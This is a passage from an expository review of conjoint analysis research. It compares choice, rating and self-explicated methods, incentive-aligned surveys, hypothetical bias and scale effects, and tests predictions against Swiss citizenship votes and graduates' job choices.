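Practice also changes choices. Johnson and Orme (1996), in *How Many Questions Should You Ask in Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?*, reanalysed 21 commercial studies with about 100,000 choice tasks, on products from beverages to airplanes. Because the software generated a different questionnaire for each respondent, they could estimate part-worths from all respondents' answers to the first task alone, then the second task alone, and so on.

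Seven of the larger studies included both brand and price and had at least ten choices per person. On average, brand was 1.93 times as important as price in the first choice, 1.88 times in the second, 1.37 times in the third and 0.99 times in the tenth. If brand and price were the only attributes, brand's importance would have fallen from 66% to 50% within a few minutes. A change in noise is unlikely to have caused this, because it would scale both importances equally and leave their ratio unchanged, and the answers became only slightly more consistent as people made more choices.

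Johnson and Orme think that people first use brand as a stand-in for other qualities and then become "better shoppers", who notice finer differences and give more attention to price. People seem to learn some of this from an earlier conjoint interview. Brand lost about 25% of its importance relative to price between the first and second halves of the questionnaire when people had not done an earlier interview, and 5 to 10% when they had.

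Individual studies varied a lot around those averages. Brand's importance relative to price fell in all ten studies without an earlier task. In the eight studies with one, it fell in four, stayed level in one and rose in three. The earlier task was not assigned at random, so differences between the products could account for part of the contrast.

The trend complicates the finding that brand weighs more in ratings and price more in choices. Compared with a ratings survey of the same product, a choice survey could easily show more weight on brand with two choices per person, and could show less with ten.

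Johnson and Orme leave open which answers are correct. The first choice is the least affected by the survey, so it may be the best guide to impulse purchases. They think later choices are a better guide for expensive products, which buyers usually compare at length. But in the longest questionnaires, respondents spent only about 12 seconds on each of the last choices, a third of the time they spent on the first. These respondents may have settled on a rule and stopped considering the options, which would also make their answers more consistent.

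### Adding one kind of question to another

If different questions bring out different weights, a model that combines them might predict better than one based on any single type. In the refrigerator study, the combined models consistently did. When the researchers added ACA's self-explicated answers to the full-profile ratings, the resulting model predicted as well as ACA. ACA's advantage over plain ratings therefore seems to come from asking people directly what they want, not from its pair comparisons. The most accurate model used the self-explicated answers, the pair comparisons and the ratings together.

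The researchers took this as a sign that each kind of question captures a different part of how people choose. But a model with three sources also has more answers, and more answers of the same kind help too. When Johnson and Orme compared part-worths from two random halves of each sample, doubling the number of choices per person reduced the disagreement between the halves by about 30%. Showing that variety itself helps would require comparing the same number of answers, such as 16 ratings and 16 graded pairs against 32 ratings.

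Analysts also combine methods to correct a particular fault. Pinnell (1994) reports in *Multistage Conjoint Methods to Measure Price Sensitivity* that some users of ACA had found that it gave price too little weight and so predicted too many sales for expensive products. Pinnell mentions two possible causes. First, when a pair includes a higher-quality computer, people may assume that it is also faster and more reliable, though the survey lists speed and reliability separately. They then count the same benefit several times but the price only once. Second, ACA may make people attend to every attribute, which takes weight away from the major ones, probably including price.

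If a study underestimates how much buyers care about price, it overestimates the dollar value of everything else. Suppose it estimates that a better brand and a $1,000 saving are each worth one unit to a buyer. The brand then appears to be worth $1,000. If the saving is really worth two units, the brand is worth only $500.

Pinnell tested a remedy called dual conjoint. The 652 participants, who all expected to take part in buying computers for a business, first did an ACA interview with 11 attributes. They then answered a second set of questions about six of those attributes, either comparing pairs of computers on a rating scale or choosing among three computers and "none". The analyst used the second task to work out the weight of price and kept ACA's part-worths for the other attributes.

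For the test, people ranked the computers in several holdout sets of three, and Pinnell checked each method's predictions against every pair in those rankings. ACA alone got 82.9% of the pairs right. The ceiling was about 91%, given how often people contradicted themselves when they repeated the task. None of the combinations changed ACA's score by as much as one percentage point, and the differences between ACA and the dual methods were not significant. Correcting ACA's price weight separately for each person did not help either, partly because some corrections came out negative, which implied that the person preferred higher prices. Applying the same correction to everyone helped very slightly.

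This supports combining methods much less strongly than the refrigerator study does. ACA already contained two kinds of questions, though, and the second task usually changed only one of its 11 weights. Hit rates are also a poor way to detect this fault. Pinnell gives an example of two sets of predicted market shares with the same average error. In one, the errors are unrelated to price, while in the other the model overestimates the shares of products priced above average and underestimates the shares of those priced below it. The second set would badly mislead a manufacturer, who couldn't detect the problem from the average error.

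### Quick choices and a ten-minute discussion

In conference proceedings published by Sawtooth Software (1997), Bryan Orme, Mark Alpert and Ethan Christensen complained that researchers put perhaps 95% of their effort into measuring part-worths and 5% into measuring what the part-worths are supposed to predict. Like Louviere and colleagues, they thought that holdout tasks mostly measure consistency. People also answer these tasks in well under a minute, whereas hardly anyone buys a computer that quickly.

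In their own study, 80 MBA students advised on personal computers for a new lab at their business school. Each student did an ACA interview, which took about eight minutes, and a ratings task, which took about 13. For the ratings, they sorted 22 cards into four piles and then scored each card from 0 to 100. They also did five ordinary holdout tasks with three computers each, which took 26 to 48 seconds per task.

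The ratings predicted these quick choices better than ACA did, with 82.4% of the implied pairs right against 76.9%. Unlike the refrigerator study, this one found no significant effect of task order, but with 80 students it could have missed one. Sorting the cards into piles before scoring them may also have been enough of a warm-up.

The attribute importances explain the gap. The table leaves out brand and keyboard type because people disagreed about which levels were best. The last column comes from a group exercise.

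| Attribute | ACA | Ratings | Quick choices | Group exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet access | 21.5% | 24.6% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Memory | 19.8% | 21.6% | 23.8% | 22.9% |
| Price | 15.0% | 16.5% | 18.1% | 16.2% |
| Hard drive | 14.0% | 14.1% | 12.2% | 7.2% |
| Warranty | 11.6% | 10.2% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Processor | 10.7% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Number of lab assistants | 7.4% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 8.8% |
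| Standard deviation (points) | 4.6 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 |

ACA's importances are the most evenly spread across attributes. Suppose one computer has Internet access but the worst warranty and processor, and another has the best warranty and processor but no Internet access. The second wins by 22.3 to 21.5 using ACA's importances, but the first wins by 24.6 to 19.7 using the ratings and by 25.7 to 17.9 using the quick choices.

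Orme, Alpert and Christensen then rescaled each student's ACA part-worths so that the attribute importances matched those from the same student's ratings. ACA's score rose to 82.6%, level with that of the ratings, so the two methods had differed mainly in how much weight they gave each attribute. This shows that the importances from the ratings resembled those in the quick choices, but not that they were right. Both tasks show a whole computer with nine attributes at once, and someone who saves effort by ignoring the minor attributes when rating will probably do the same when choosing.

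ACA's attribute weights are even partly because of its questionnaire. People rated each attribute's importance on a four-point scale, so no attribute could start with more than four times the weight of another. In the quick choices, Internet access counted 11 times as much as the number of lab assistants.

The group exercise was meant to resemble a considered purchase. Students spent ten minutes in committees of three ranking four computers, and then each recorded a personal ranking. The researchers expected people who thought harder to take more attributes into account, which would make the importances more even and help ACA.

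The attributes' importances were about as uneven as before. The importance of the number of lab assistants rose from 2.3% to 8.8%, the sort of change the researchers had predicted, but that of the hard drive fell from 12.2% to 7.2%. The ratings still predicted better than ACA, by 76.7% to 73.3%, although this difference was not significant.

This evidence is weak in either direction. Each student ranked only one set of computers, and most kept their committee's ranking, so there were only about 27 independent decisions. Nobody repeated the exercise, so we don't know how accurately any method could have predicted the rankings. Both methods scored lower than on the quick choices, but a student who gave in to two others would be hard to predict from his or her own part-worths. The researchers suspected that the students had taken the exercise less seriously than hoped, but also accepted that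 careful decisions may not involve more even weights.

### Which method should pick your laptop?

Joel Huber, who worked on both the refrigerator study and the ski-trip experiments, gave a paper at the same Sawtooth Software conference on when to use each method. Choice was becoming the favourite method, and Huber agreed that it serves one purpose very well, predicting how people will immediately react to competing offers, especially when brands and prices change and buyers consider only a few familiar attributes. In Huber's view, people making choices concentrate on the most important attributes, reject options with a very bad feature, and give extra weight to concrete, immediate things such as today's price.

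Graded pairs encourage a longer view. If a question asks how much battery life would make up for two extra pounds of weight, people think about how they generally travel rather than about their next trip. Self-explicated questions can cover many attributes and require the least simplification. Huber admitted that both methods may give minor attributes too much weight and the worst levels too little.

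Even so, Huber recommended these two methods to firms that want satisfied customers, and advised particular caution with choice. Buyers take shortcuts, but they also learn from experience and from one another. A firm that designs products around hasty choices may sell things people later regret buying.

Huber closed with a thought experiment in which you win a laptop at the conference but can't pick it yourself. Instead, you choose whether self-explicated questions, graded pairs, ratings or choices will be used to measure your values, and you get the laptop that scores highest. According to Huber, most knowledgeable people dislike the question, but when pressed they prefer self-explicated questions or graded pairs. Huber gives no count, and specialists who have read about the faults of choice are not typical laptop buyers.

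The ski-trip experiments, an early version of which Huber cited in the paper, conflict with one part of the case against choice, the claim that it makes people exaggerate the main attribute. Huber and colleagues found that choices gave that attribute slightly too little weight. People did simplify by neglecting the least important attribute, which lost about half its weight in the first study. That was a loss of less than five percentage points, because the attribute made up only 9% of the total to begin with. The experiments also confirmed that choices put too much weight on the worst levels.

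In the computer study, the quick choices gave steeper importances than ACA did. Huber's account suggests that the choices were too steep, but the ski-trip results make it at least as likely that ACA was too flat. The ski-trip study cannot settle which is right, because it did not include ACA and kept the correct values on the screen.

Researchers can also change the methods to reduce their faults. Sorting cards into piles makes ratings more like choices, because people compare the cards within each pile. Huber suggested making choices less demanding by showing fewer options, or options that differ on fewer attributes. But Jon Pinnell and Sherry Englert, who presented a comparison of sets of two, four and seven options at the conference, advised against pairs, which people seemed to process differently. Pairs also predicted less well, gave less stable part-worths and saved little time.

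### The reply: predict the behaviour you care about

Carl Finkbeiner, a market researcher who commented on Huber's paper, agreed that the context of a question affects the answer, but drew a different lesson, that a survey should imitate the situation in which people will really decide. If shoppers reject every laptop with a short warranty without looking further, a method that leads them to weigh the warranty sensibly will give the wrong sales forecast. The model should therefore include errors that buyers will repeat in the shop.

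Finkbeiner also disputed some of Huber's facts. Huber thought that pair comparisons encourage people to consider more attributes, while Finkbeiner believed that they lead people to oversimplify, as choices do. Finkbeiner checked nine readily available studies and found several in which ratings and choices did not put more weight on the bad levels than self-explicated answers did. The computer study supports Huber on this last point. In all five attributes with numerical levels, choices showed the strongest tendency to treat the step from worst to middle as larger than the step from middle to best.

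The same principle weakens the usual test. Finkbeiner pointed out that holdout choices favour choice models, because people answer them in the same setting as the choice questions used to fit the model. By that logic, asking people to rate new profiles would favour ratings. A choice model's win on holdout choices is therefore good evidence only if the real decision resembles those choices.

Huber and Finkbeiner disagree less than it first seems, because keeping a laptop, returning it or buying the same make again is also behaviour. A firm could give people laptops selected by different methods and ask a year later who was still happy with theirs. Huber's recommendation implies that the self-explicated and graded-pair groups would be happier, but the paper has no such data. Orme and colleagues called for tests against actual purchases, but warned that even a good test would not settle the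 question for every product, since the best method for computers may not be the best for bubble gum.

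## Experiments in which answers have real consequences

The students who ranked computers for the business school's lab did not have to pay for any of them, and most people who answer conjoint surveys are in the same position. They lose nothing by answering hastily or by picking the most expensive laptop. Researchers can change this by letting the answers affect what a person receives or pays, a method they call incentive alignment.

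### Turning a survey answer into a purchase

In *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005) used the most direct method, which is to draw one of each person's choices at random at the end of the survey and carry it out. Someone who picked a $900 laptop in that question pays $900 and gets it, while someone who picked "none of these" keeps the money. Since any question could be the one that counts, people do best to treat each as a real purchase. But the researcher must be able to supply every product in the survey, including combinations of features that nobody sells.

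The method in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) needs only one real product. The researcher estimates a person's part-worths and uses them to calculate the most that person would pay for the product, which is the price at which buying it is worth the same as buying nothing. Suppose a laptop is worth 3 units before accounting for price, buying nothing is worth 1, and each $100 of the price subtracts 0.2. The person would then pay at most $1,000 for the laptop.

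The researcher then draws a price at random. If it is $850, the person buys the laptop at that price. If it is $1,100, there is no sale. Because the person's answers don't affect the price, exaggerating can only make them pay more than the laptop is worth to them, and understating can only make them miss a good deal.

This procedure is hard to explain to participants and requires an estimate of what money is worth to them. Dong and colleagues (2010), in *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments*, therefore proposed ranking a list of real products by each person's part-worths and giving the person the top-ranked one. Participants do not know what is on the list, so they cannot tailor their answers to it.

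In both methods the reward depends on a statistical estimate. Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint*, suspect that people may find this opaque and try less hard than when the researcher carries out one of their choices. If so, it does not seem to matter much. Schramm (2025), in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, pooled 134 results from 34 articles and found that the indirect methods improved predictions no less than the direct one.

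### How much the predictions improve

The first experiment by Ding, Grewal and Liechty used Chinese dinners. One group made hypothetical choices, and the other knew that one of its choices would be binding. The researchers used each person's part-worths to predict a real choice among 20 dinners and "none". Their predictions were right for 26% of the hypothetical group and 48% of the other group. A random guess would be right about 5% of the time.

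With about 27 people in each group, those percentages amount to roughly 7 correct predictions in one group and 13 in the other. A simple test on these numbers gives a p-value of about 0.09, so chance could have produced the gap. In a second experiment, with combinations of snacks, the hit rate rose from 13% to 18%, a difference of one or two people.

Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues collected the later studies in a table. These are some of the results:

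| Product and year | People per group | Options | Hypothetical choices | Consequential choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese dinners, 2005 | 27 | 20 and none | 26% | 48% |
| iPod nano, 2007 | 59 | 16 and none | 17% | 36% |
| Camcorders, tested during the interview, 2009 | 53 | 10 | 29% | 35% |
| Camcorders, tested two weeks later, 2009 | 53 | 10 | 32% | 32% |
| Weekend trips, 2010 | 43 | 9 | 24% | 41% |
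| Film streaming, largest gain of four tests, 2015 | 35 | 2 | 34% | 54% |
| Film streaming, smallest gain of four tests, 2015 | 33 | 3 | 90% | 89% |
| Digital cameras, largest gain of three methods, 2016 | 23 | 16 and none | 14% or 21% | 62% |
| Music streaming, 2016 | 478 | 3 and none | 49% | 59% |
| Smartwatches, 2019 | 263 | 12 and none | 24% | 33% |

(The camera study had two hypothetical groups, which received different fixed payments.)

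The gains in hit rate range from zero to more than 40 percentage points, but the extremes come from small groups. A model that already predicts 90% of choices has almost no room for improvement, while the gain of 20 points started from a hit rate of 34% with two options, below the 50% expected by chance. The two studies with hundreds of people per group, on music streaming and smartwatches, found gains of 10 and 9 points.

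The music study is unusual because the researchers described a reward scheme to participants but never carried it out, so believing that the answers would count was apparently enough to have an effect.

Schramm puts the average improvement in hit rates at 12%. If this is a relative gain, like the percentages in the older table, it would raise a hit rate of 30% to about 34%, a much smaller improvement than most of the early studies suggested. The improvement was larger for durable goods and services than for everyday goods, and it grew with the chance of actually receiving a reward. That chance is often small, and in the smartwatch study it was 1 in 500.

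### Real consequences or better questions?

All the studies in the table compare hypothetical choices with consequential ones, so they do not show how much the consequences matter relative to the form of the question. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues varied both in four experiments. Their alternative to standard choice questions was adaptive choice-based conjoint (ACBC), a newer method than ACA. People first build their ideal product from features with stated prices. They then see similar products and say whether each is a possibility, and the program asks which features they must have or could never accept. The products not ruled out go into a knockout tournament, in which the person picks the best of about three at a time until one is left.

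The first experiment took place in a laboratory, where 278 people considered pizza menus. Everybody received a voucher for a pizza from a local restaurant and whatever was left of €15. In the consequential groups, a virtual coin toss decided whether the voucher depended on the conjoint survey or on a separate choice among 16 menus, which was also the holdout task. In the hypothetical group, only the holdout task counted. The other experiments used PlayStation bundles, food processors and fitness trackers, and gave products only to the winners of a lottery. These are the hit rates, with an average over three holdout tasks for the food processors:

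| Product | Standard choices, hypothetical | Standard choices, consequential | ACBC, hypothetical | ACBC, consequential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pizza menus | – | 22% | 33% | 49% |
| PlayStation bundles | – | 49% | 44% | 57% |
| Food processors | 23% | 32% | 38% | 46% |
| Fitness trackers | – | – | 36% | 45% |

For food processors, making standard choices consequential raised the hit rate by about 10 points, close to the figures from the two large studies. Switching to ACBC without consequences raised it by 15 points. Across the three experiments that allow the comparison, hypothetical ACBC and consequential standard choices did not differ significantly. A better set of questions can therefore help about as much as real stakes, which is useful when choices are hard to make consequential, as with cars, prescription drugs and products that do not exist yet.

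People whose answers had real consequences spent about 5% longer on each task, but the consequences had no statistically significant effect on scale, a measure of how consistent answers are. Adaptive choice-based conjoint (ACBC) raised scale by about half.

In one holdout task, people ranked six food processors and had a better chance of winning the ones they ranked higher. Adding real consequences to the conjoint questions hardly improved predictions of these rankings. The average correlation between predicted and actual order went from 0.29 to 0.31 with standard choices and from 0.42 to 0.41 with ACBC. If real stakes had corrected the weights of all the attributes, the whole ranking should have become easier to predict, not just the first choice.

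These experiments use ratings only at the end of ACBC, when people can rate on a five-point scale how likely they would be to buy several of the products. The ratings help the analyst estimate the value of buying nothing. In holdout tasks that let people decline to buy, adding them raised the hit rate by 12 points for PlayStation bundles and 5 points for food processors. Louviere and colleagues criticised ratings for lacking a natural baseline such as buying nothing, but here a few ratings added information about that baseline that the choices had not provided.

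### Do ratings need real consequences too?

A full test would compare how well hypothetical and consequential ratings, and hypothetical and consequential choices, predict the same purchases. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021) did part of this with snacks in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*. In the first experiment, 181 people who had not eaten for three hours evaluated 144 snacks on a scale from 0 to 4. They then made 300 choices between pairs of snacks, and one of those choices could determine what they got to eat.

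One group rated how much it would like to eat each snack, with nothing at stake. A second group gave the same ratings, but knew that the researchers might draw two snacks and hand over the one with the higher rating. A third group stated how many dollars each snack was worth to it, and the researchers might draw a snack and a price, as in Ding's method. A second experiment repeated this online with 206 people, 80 snacks and 200 choices. The table shows how often people chose the snack they had valued more highly, with ties broken at random:

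| How people valued the snacks | Laboratory | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings, nothing at stake | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Ratings, consequential | 76.1% | 73.2% |
| Dollar values, consequential | 71.8% | 71.3% |

In the laboratory, both kinds of rating predicted significantly better than dollar values. Online, the three groups did not differ significantly overall, and the ratings led by only about two points.

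Hascher and colleagues had expected the consequential ratings to do best. Given their standard errors, the benefit from consequences could be at most about 1.5 points in the laboratory and 3 points online, well below the 10 points that consequences added in the larger choice surveys. This may be partly because people know how much they like crisps and chocolate and can easily say so. The snack choices also involved no prices, so nobody could be careless about spending money.

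The reward for ratings, though, only encourages people to put the snacks in the right order. Someone who rates two snacks 4 and 1 receives the same snack as someone who rates them 4 and 3.9, so the scheme doesn't reward people for saying truthfully how much better one is than the other. Part-worths estimated from ratings depend on the size of that difference.

The people who stated dollar values took longer per snack than the others and did not give more ties or zeros, so they were not careless. But they used less of the scale. In the laboratory the average value was $1.09 out of a possible $4, and each person's values were much closer together than the ratings were. Small random errors can easily reverse the order of two close values. When Hascher and colleagues left out all pairs within half a point of each other, the gap between dollar values and hypothetical ratings in the laboratory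 shrank to 2.5 points. Online, where the gap was only about two points to begin with, it did not shrink.

Drawing a random price also gives people a weak reason to be exact. Suppose a snack is worth $1.00 to someone who says $1.40. The mistake matters only if the price falls between those amounts, which happens one time in ten if every price from $0 to $4 is equally likely. The person then overpays by 20 cents on average, so the expected loss is 2 cents. The weak incentive cannot be the main reason for the poor predictions, because the hypothetical ratings gave people no reason to be exact.

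### People say they would pay more than they do

Dollar values have an advantage over ratings because a firm can compare them with a price. But hypothetical answers about money tend to be too high, an error known as hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 115 comparisons from 77 studies and found that people said they would pay 21% more, on average, than they would when the money was real.

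Schmidt and Bijmolt found that asking people directly what they would pay was more accurate than using indirect methods, mostly choice-based conjoint, although pricing textbooks often advise against direct questions and recommend conjoint analysis instead. In their base case (everyday goods, participants who are not all students, and researchers who explain the payment rules), direct questions overstated real values by 9% and indirect methods by 19%. For specialty goods, which people search hard for, the overstatements were 28% and 40%. Samples made up only of students were more accurate, with errors of −2% and 7%.

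Only 30 of the 115 comparisons involved indirect methods, and most of the contrast is between different studies, which may differ in other ways. Schmidt and Bijmolt also compared choices with stated prices rather than ratings. Still, a choice survey's resemblance to shopping is evidently not enough to make people careful with hypothetical money.

A survey can have hypothetical bias and still get the relative weights of the attributes right. The laptop above was worth 3 units before the price, buying nothing was worth 1, and each $100 in price took away 0.2, so the most the person would pay was $1,000. A hypothetical survey could put this at $1,190 in two ways. People may care too little about price when they answer, so that $100 takes away only 0.168, and the survey then also overstates the dollar value of every feature by 19%. Or they may be too reluctant to pick "none", so that buying nothing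 appears to be worth 0.62. The dollar values of the features are then correct, and only the forecast of how many people will buy is too high.

The food processor experiment shows how much the form of the question can matter here. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues estimated the most that the median person would pay for each possible food processor, and averaged the results:

| | Hypothetical | Consequential |
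| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard choices | €370 | €357 |
| ACBC | €193 | €169 |

Making the choices consequential lowered the estimate by €13 or €24, while changing the questions lowered it by almost half. Hypothetical ACBC and consequential standard choices had predicted people's choices about equally well, but the estimate for the average food processor was €193 with the first and €357 with the second. A firm that picked its method by hit rate would have missed this difference.

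The lower estimates are probably closer to the truth. Both estimates from standard choices exceed €351, the highest price in the survey, so they depend on extrapolation. A separate group of participants, who took no conjoint survey, also made two choices in which they could decline to buy. The standard surveys' predictions of the shares in these choices were off by 7 to 15 percentage points, and ACBC's by 6 to 10. But in ACBC, people first add features at stated prices, which could make price more prominent than it would be in a shop.

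### Forecasts can change while the weights stay the same

Real consequences can also affect scale, the size of the part-worths relative to the randomness of the choices. Most research on conjoint analysis has concentrated on estimating the relative part-worths accurately, which is enough to calculate what a feature is worth in dollars. Hauser, Eggers and Selove (2019), in *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, show that a firm also needs to know the scale to set a price when competitors can respond.

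In the earlier laptop example, the part-worths from choices were 1.59 for a known brand and 1.99 for a price cut of $300. Suppose two firms sell identical laptops at the same price, and one of them cuts its price by $100. The logit formula predicts that its share will rise from 50% to 66%. Halving the scale halves both part-worths, and the share then rises only to 58%. The brand is still worth about $240, but the price cut wins half as many customers, so the firms have less reason to undercut each other and both can charge more.

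Hauser and colleagues measured scale in a survey about smartwatches that differed in colour, face, band and price. Some people saw realistic pictures that they could view from several angles, and others saw mostly text. In each of these groups, half the people had a 1-in-500 chance of receiving a watch, cash or both, worth $500 in total, according to their answers. Three weeks later, 1,044 of the participants chose among 12 watches and "none", a task meant to resemble a real market. The table gives scale relative to the hypothetical text survey:

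| Version of the survey | Scale in the survey | Scale three weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text, hypothetical | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Text, consequential | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Pictures, hypothetical | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Pictures, consequential | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The people who read text and had nothing at stake gave the most consistent answers during the survey, probably because short descriptions are easy to compare. But their part-worths were the furthest from the right size for the later choice, in which the random part was nearly three times as large as in the survey. A researcher who judged the four surveys by consistency would have preferred the worst one. Pictures helped more than real consequences did, although researchers have paid less attention to pictures.

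For two competing watches, the calculated price varied by $158 over the range of scales Hauser and colleagues considered. At 2016 sales of about 12 million Apple Watches, that would be a difference of more than $1.8 billion in revenue.

Scale can change which product a firm should make. About two thirds of the participants preferred silver watches to gold ones. Suppose one firm already sells a silver watch and a second firm is choosing a colour. When scale is high, price competition between two silver watches would be so strong that the second firm earns more by making a gold one (81.2 against 72.7, in relative profits). When scale is low, price competition is weaker, and the second firm earns more with silver (112.6 against 106.6). The more profitable colour changes at a scale of about 0.6. The uncorrected estimates from all four surveys imply that the second firm should make a gold watch.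 After correction for the later choices, the estimates from the hypothetical text survey favour silver, and those from the consequential survey with pictures show little difference between the two colours.

The relative part-worths also changed. Hit rates for the later choice rose from 24% with hypothetical text to 39% with pictures and consequences together, and a change of scale alone cannot alter a hit rate. The watch band gained the most, with the difference between the best and worst bands rising from $282 in the hypothetical text survey to $369 in the consequential survey with pictures. The importance of price fell from about 18% to 16%. The pictures are the likelier cause, because real stakes should, if anything, make people care more about money, and a leather band is easier to appreciate when you can see it.

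## Forecasts checked against markets, votes and job decisions

In an incentive-aligned survey, respondents may win a smartwatch, but the researcher still picks the options and when they decide. Other studies compare survey results with decisions people made for their own reasons, such as which job to take. These comparisons are hard to do well because the researcher needs to know what people decided and what they knew about each option at the time.

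None of the 12 studies below tests both numerical ratings and choices against the same real decision, so they also provide little evidence about how the two compare. A study of Swiss votes comes closest, since some of its respondents accepted or rejected people one at a time while others chose between two. Two studies of job decisions compare self-explicated weights with conjoint analysis. The other nine each test only one kind of question.

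### Voting on new citizens

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums to decide which foreign residents could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, and accepted or rejected the applicants one at a time in a secret ballot. Anyone who got more yes than no votes became Swiss.

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used these votes to test several survey formats. The leaflets show what voters knew about each applicant, so the researchers could put the same seven attributes in the survey: sex, country of origin, age, years since arrival, education, language skills and integration. Few real decisions allow this. For example, a shop's records show which laptop someone bought, but not whether the buyer noticed the warranty.

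Origin mattered far more than anything else in the real votes. Rejection was about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education made rejection about 3 points less likely, and sex, age and years since arrival made almost no difference.

In 2014, the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities. Each person completed ten tasks in one of five formats, assigned at random. The applicants appeared in a short paragraph like the one in the leaflets (a vignette) or in a table (a conjoint), and either singly or in pairs. In four of the formats, people accepted or rejected each applicant, even when they saw two together. In the fifth, they saw two applicants in a table and had to pick one. Accepting or rejecting is like rating on a two-point scale, and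 no format used a longer one.

The table shows, in percentage points, how far the estimated effects of 21 attribute levels were from their effects in the votes. The correlation is between the rejection rates each survey predicts for the real applicants and the rates predicted by a model fitted to the votes.

| Format | Average error | Largest error | Correlation | People who accepted everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
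| Pairs in a table, accept or reject | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Pairs in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | – |
| Pairs of vignettes, accept or reject | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| Single table, accept or reject | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Single vignette, accept or reject | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Students and staff, pairs in a table, forced choice | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | – |

The first two rows differ only in how people responded. Forcing a choice doubled the average error. Forced choices captured the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslavian applicants well, but greatly exaggerated the advantage of having been born in Switzerland. A likely reason is that people who are forced to choose need a tie-breaker. Someone who would accept two Dutch applicants has to turn one down, and may favor the one who has lived in Switzerland longer. Length of residence then seems to matter a lot, although this voter would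 have said yes to both in a referendum.

The first and fourth rows differ only in whether people saw one applicant or two. Showing one at a time raised the average error from 2 points to 5, and both single formats greatly underestimated the penalty for origin. In the single vignettes, none of the effects of origin differed significantly from zero. Single vignettes look the most like the leaflets, so Finkbeiner's advice to imitate the real situation needs care, because a survey can look like the real decision without making people take it as seriously.

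Hainmueller and colleagues think seeing pairs made people pay more attention. Respondents in the paired formats spent about 60% longer on the tasks but were no more likely to complain about the survey's length or difficulty. They were also less likely to accept every applicant, which is the easiest way to finish quickly and pulls all the estimated effects towards zero.

This can explain only part of the difference. If 28% of people distinguish between applicants in one format and 44% do in another, the effects in the first should be about two thirds as large, other things being equal. A penalty of 17 points would shrink to about 11, but in the single tables Croatian applicants faced no penalty compared with Dutch ones. The correlation also fell from 0.75 to below 0.5, and shrinking every effect by the same proportion would not change it. The weights may have changed, or the smaller effects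 may have been harder to estimate with at most about 400 people per format.

Bazerman's explanation for the effects of seeing options together fits better here than Hsee's. People who judged settlements one at a time cared more about fairness, and people who see a single applicant may likewise be more reluctant to discriminate. But the real voters also judged applicants one at a time, and they did discriminate, in secret and with real consequences. Hsee's explanation does not fit well because a Swiss voter doesn't need to see a second applicant to know what "from Turkey" means.

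### The wrong people, and the wrong total

The last row of the table comes from a second survey, of students and staff at a large university in Zurich, which used only the forced choice. These respondents penalised German applicants by 10 points and Austrian applicants by 8, relative to Dutch ones, and did not penalise applicants from Turkey or Yugoslavia. The results may accurately reflect how people at the university would have voted, but they did not predict votes in the municipalities. Changing the respondents reduced accuracy at least as much as changing the format. Much of the evidence on ratings and choices also comes from students, including the ski-trip experiments and the cola study.

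No format accurately predicted how many applicants voters would reject. The best format overall, which showed pairs in a table and asked for a yes or no on each applicant, implied that 21% of the real applicants would be rejected, but 37% were. The forced choice came closest on this measure, but only because it makes people reject exactly half of the applicants they see. The survey got the relative weights roughly right but the overall rejection rate wrong. Surveys about hypothetical purchases can have the same problem when they make shoppers too reluctant to pick "none".

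This was a hard test because the votes and the survey were ten years apart and the subject was sensitive. It was easy in another respect, because a voter gives up nothing personally by accepting an applicant. According to *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, there are theoretical reasons to expect stated intentions to predict behaviour less well when acting on them is risky or partly out of a person's control. Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, report that the results of such validation studies vary widely, so the average error of 2 points here is not a reliable guide to the error in other surveys.

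### Which job graduates took

Choosing the wrong first job after business school can have serious consequences for the graduate. Job choices also suit this kind of research, because a school can survey its students and later find out which jobs they accepted.

Green and Srinivasan describe a 1988 study in which Srinivasan asked MBA students about their values several months before they chose jobs. The students named any levels they found totally unacceptable, which meant they would reject a job with such a level however good the rest was. They gave self-explicated weights for the remaining levels. None of the 54 students later took a job with an unacceptable level, but this is impressive only if a fair number of them had such offers to turn down. In two other studies that Green and Srinivasan cite, many people treated levels they had called unacceptable as merely very undesirable and did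 not rule out options that had them.

An earlier study of the same kind of students had used trade-off tables, in which people compare combinations of two attributes at a time. The self-explicated weights predicted students' job choices slightly better than the tables had, but the difference was not significant, and the two studies took place in different years.

In 1997, Srinivasan and Chan Su Park tried to improve on self-explicated weights by adding conjoint analysis. People first answered direct questions about every attribute, then judged full profiles that included only the attributes most important to them personally. The researchers combined the two sets of answers. The direct questions alone predicted slightly better than the combination, but again the difference was not significant. The longer and more complicated interview therefore brought no detectable benefit, though the result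 does not show that direct questions beat conjoint analysis.

In the refrigerator study, by contrast, combining methods consistently improved predictions. One possible reason is that the predictions there were of quick holdout choices, while people looking for a job have usually thought about what they want and can report it. This would fit Huber's recommendation to use self-explicated questions for decisions people have to live with. But neither job study tested choice-based conjoint, so they don't show that it would have done worse.

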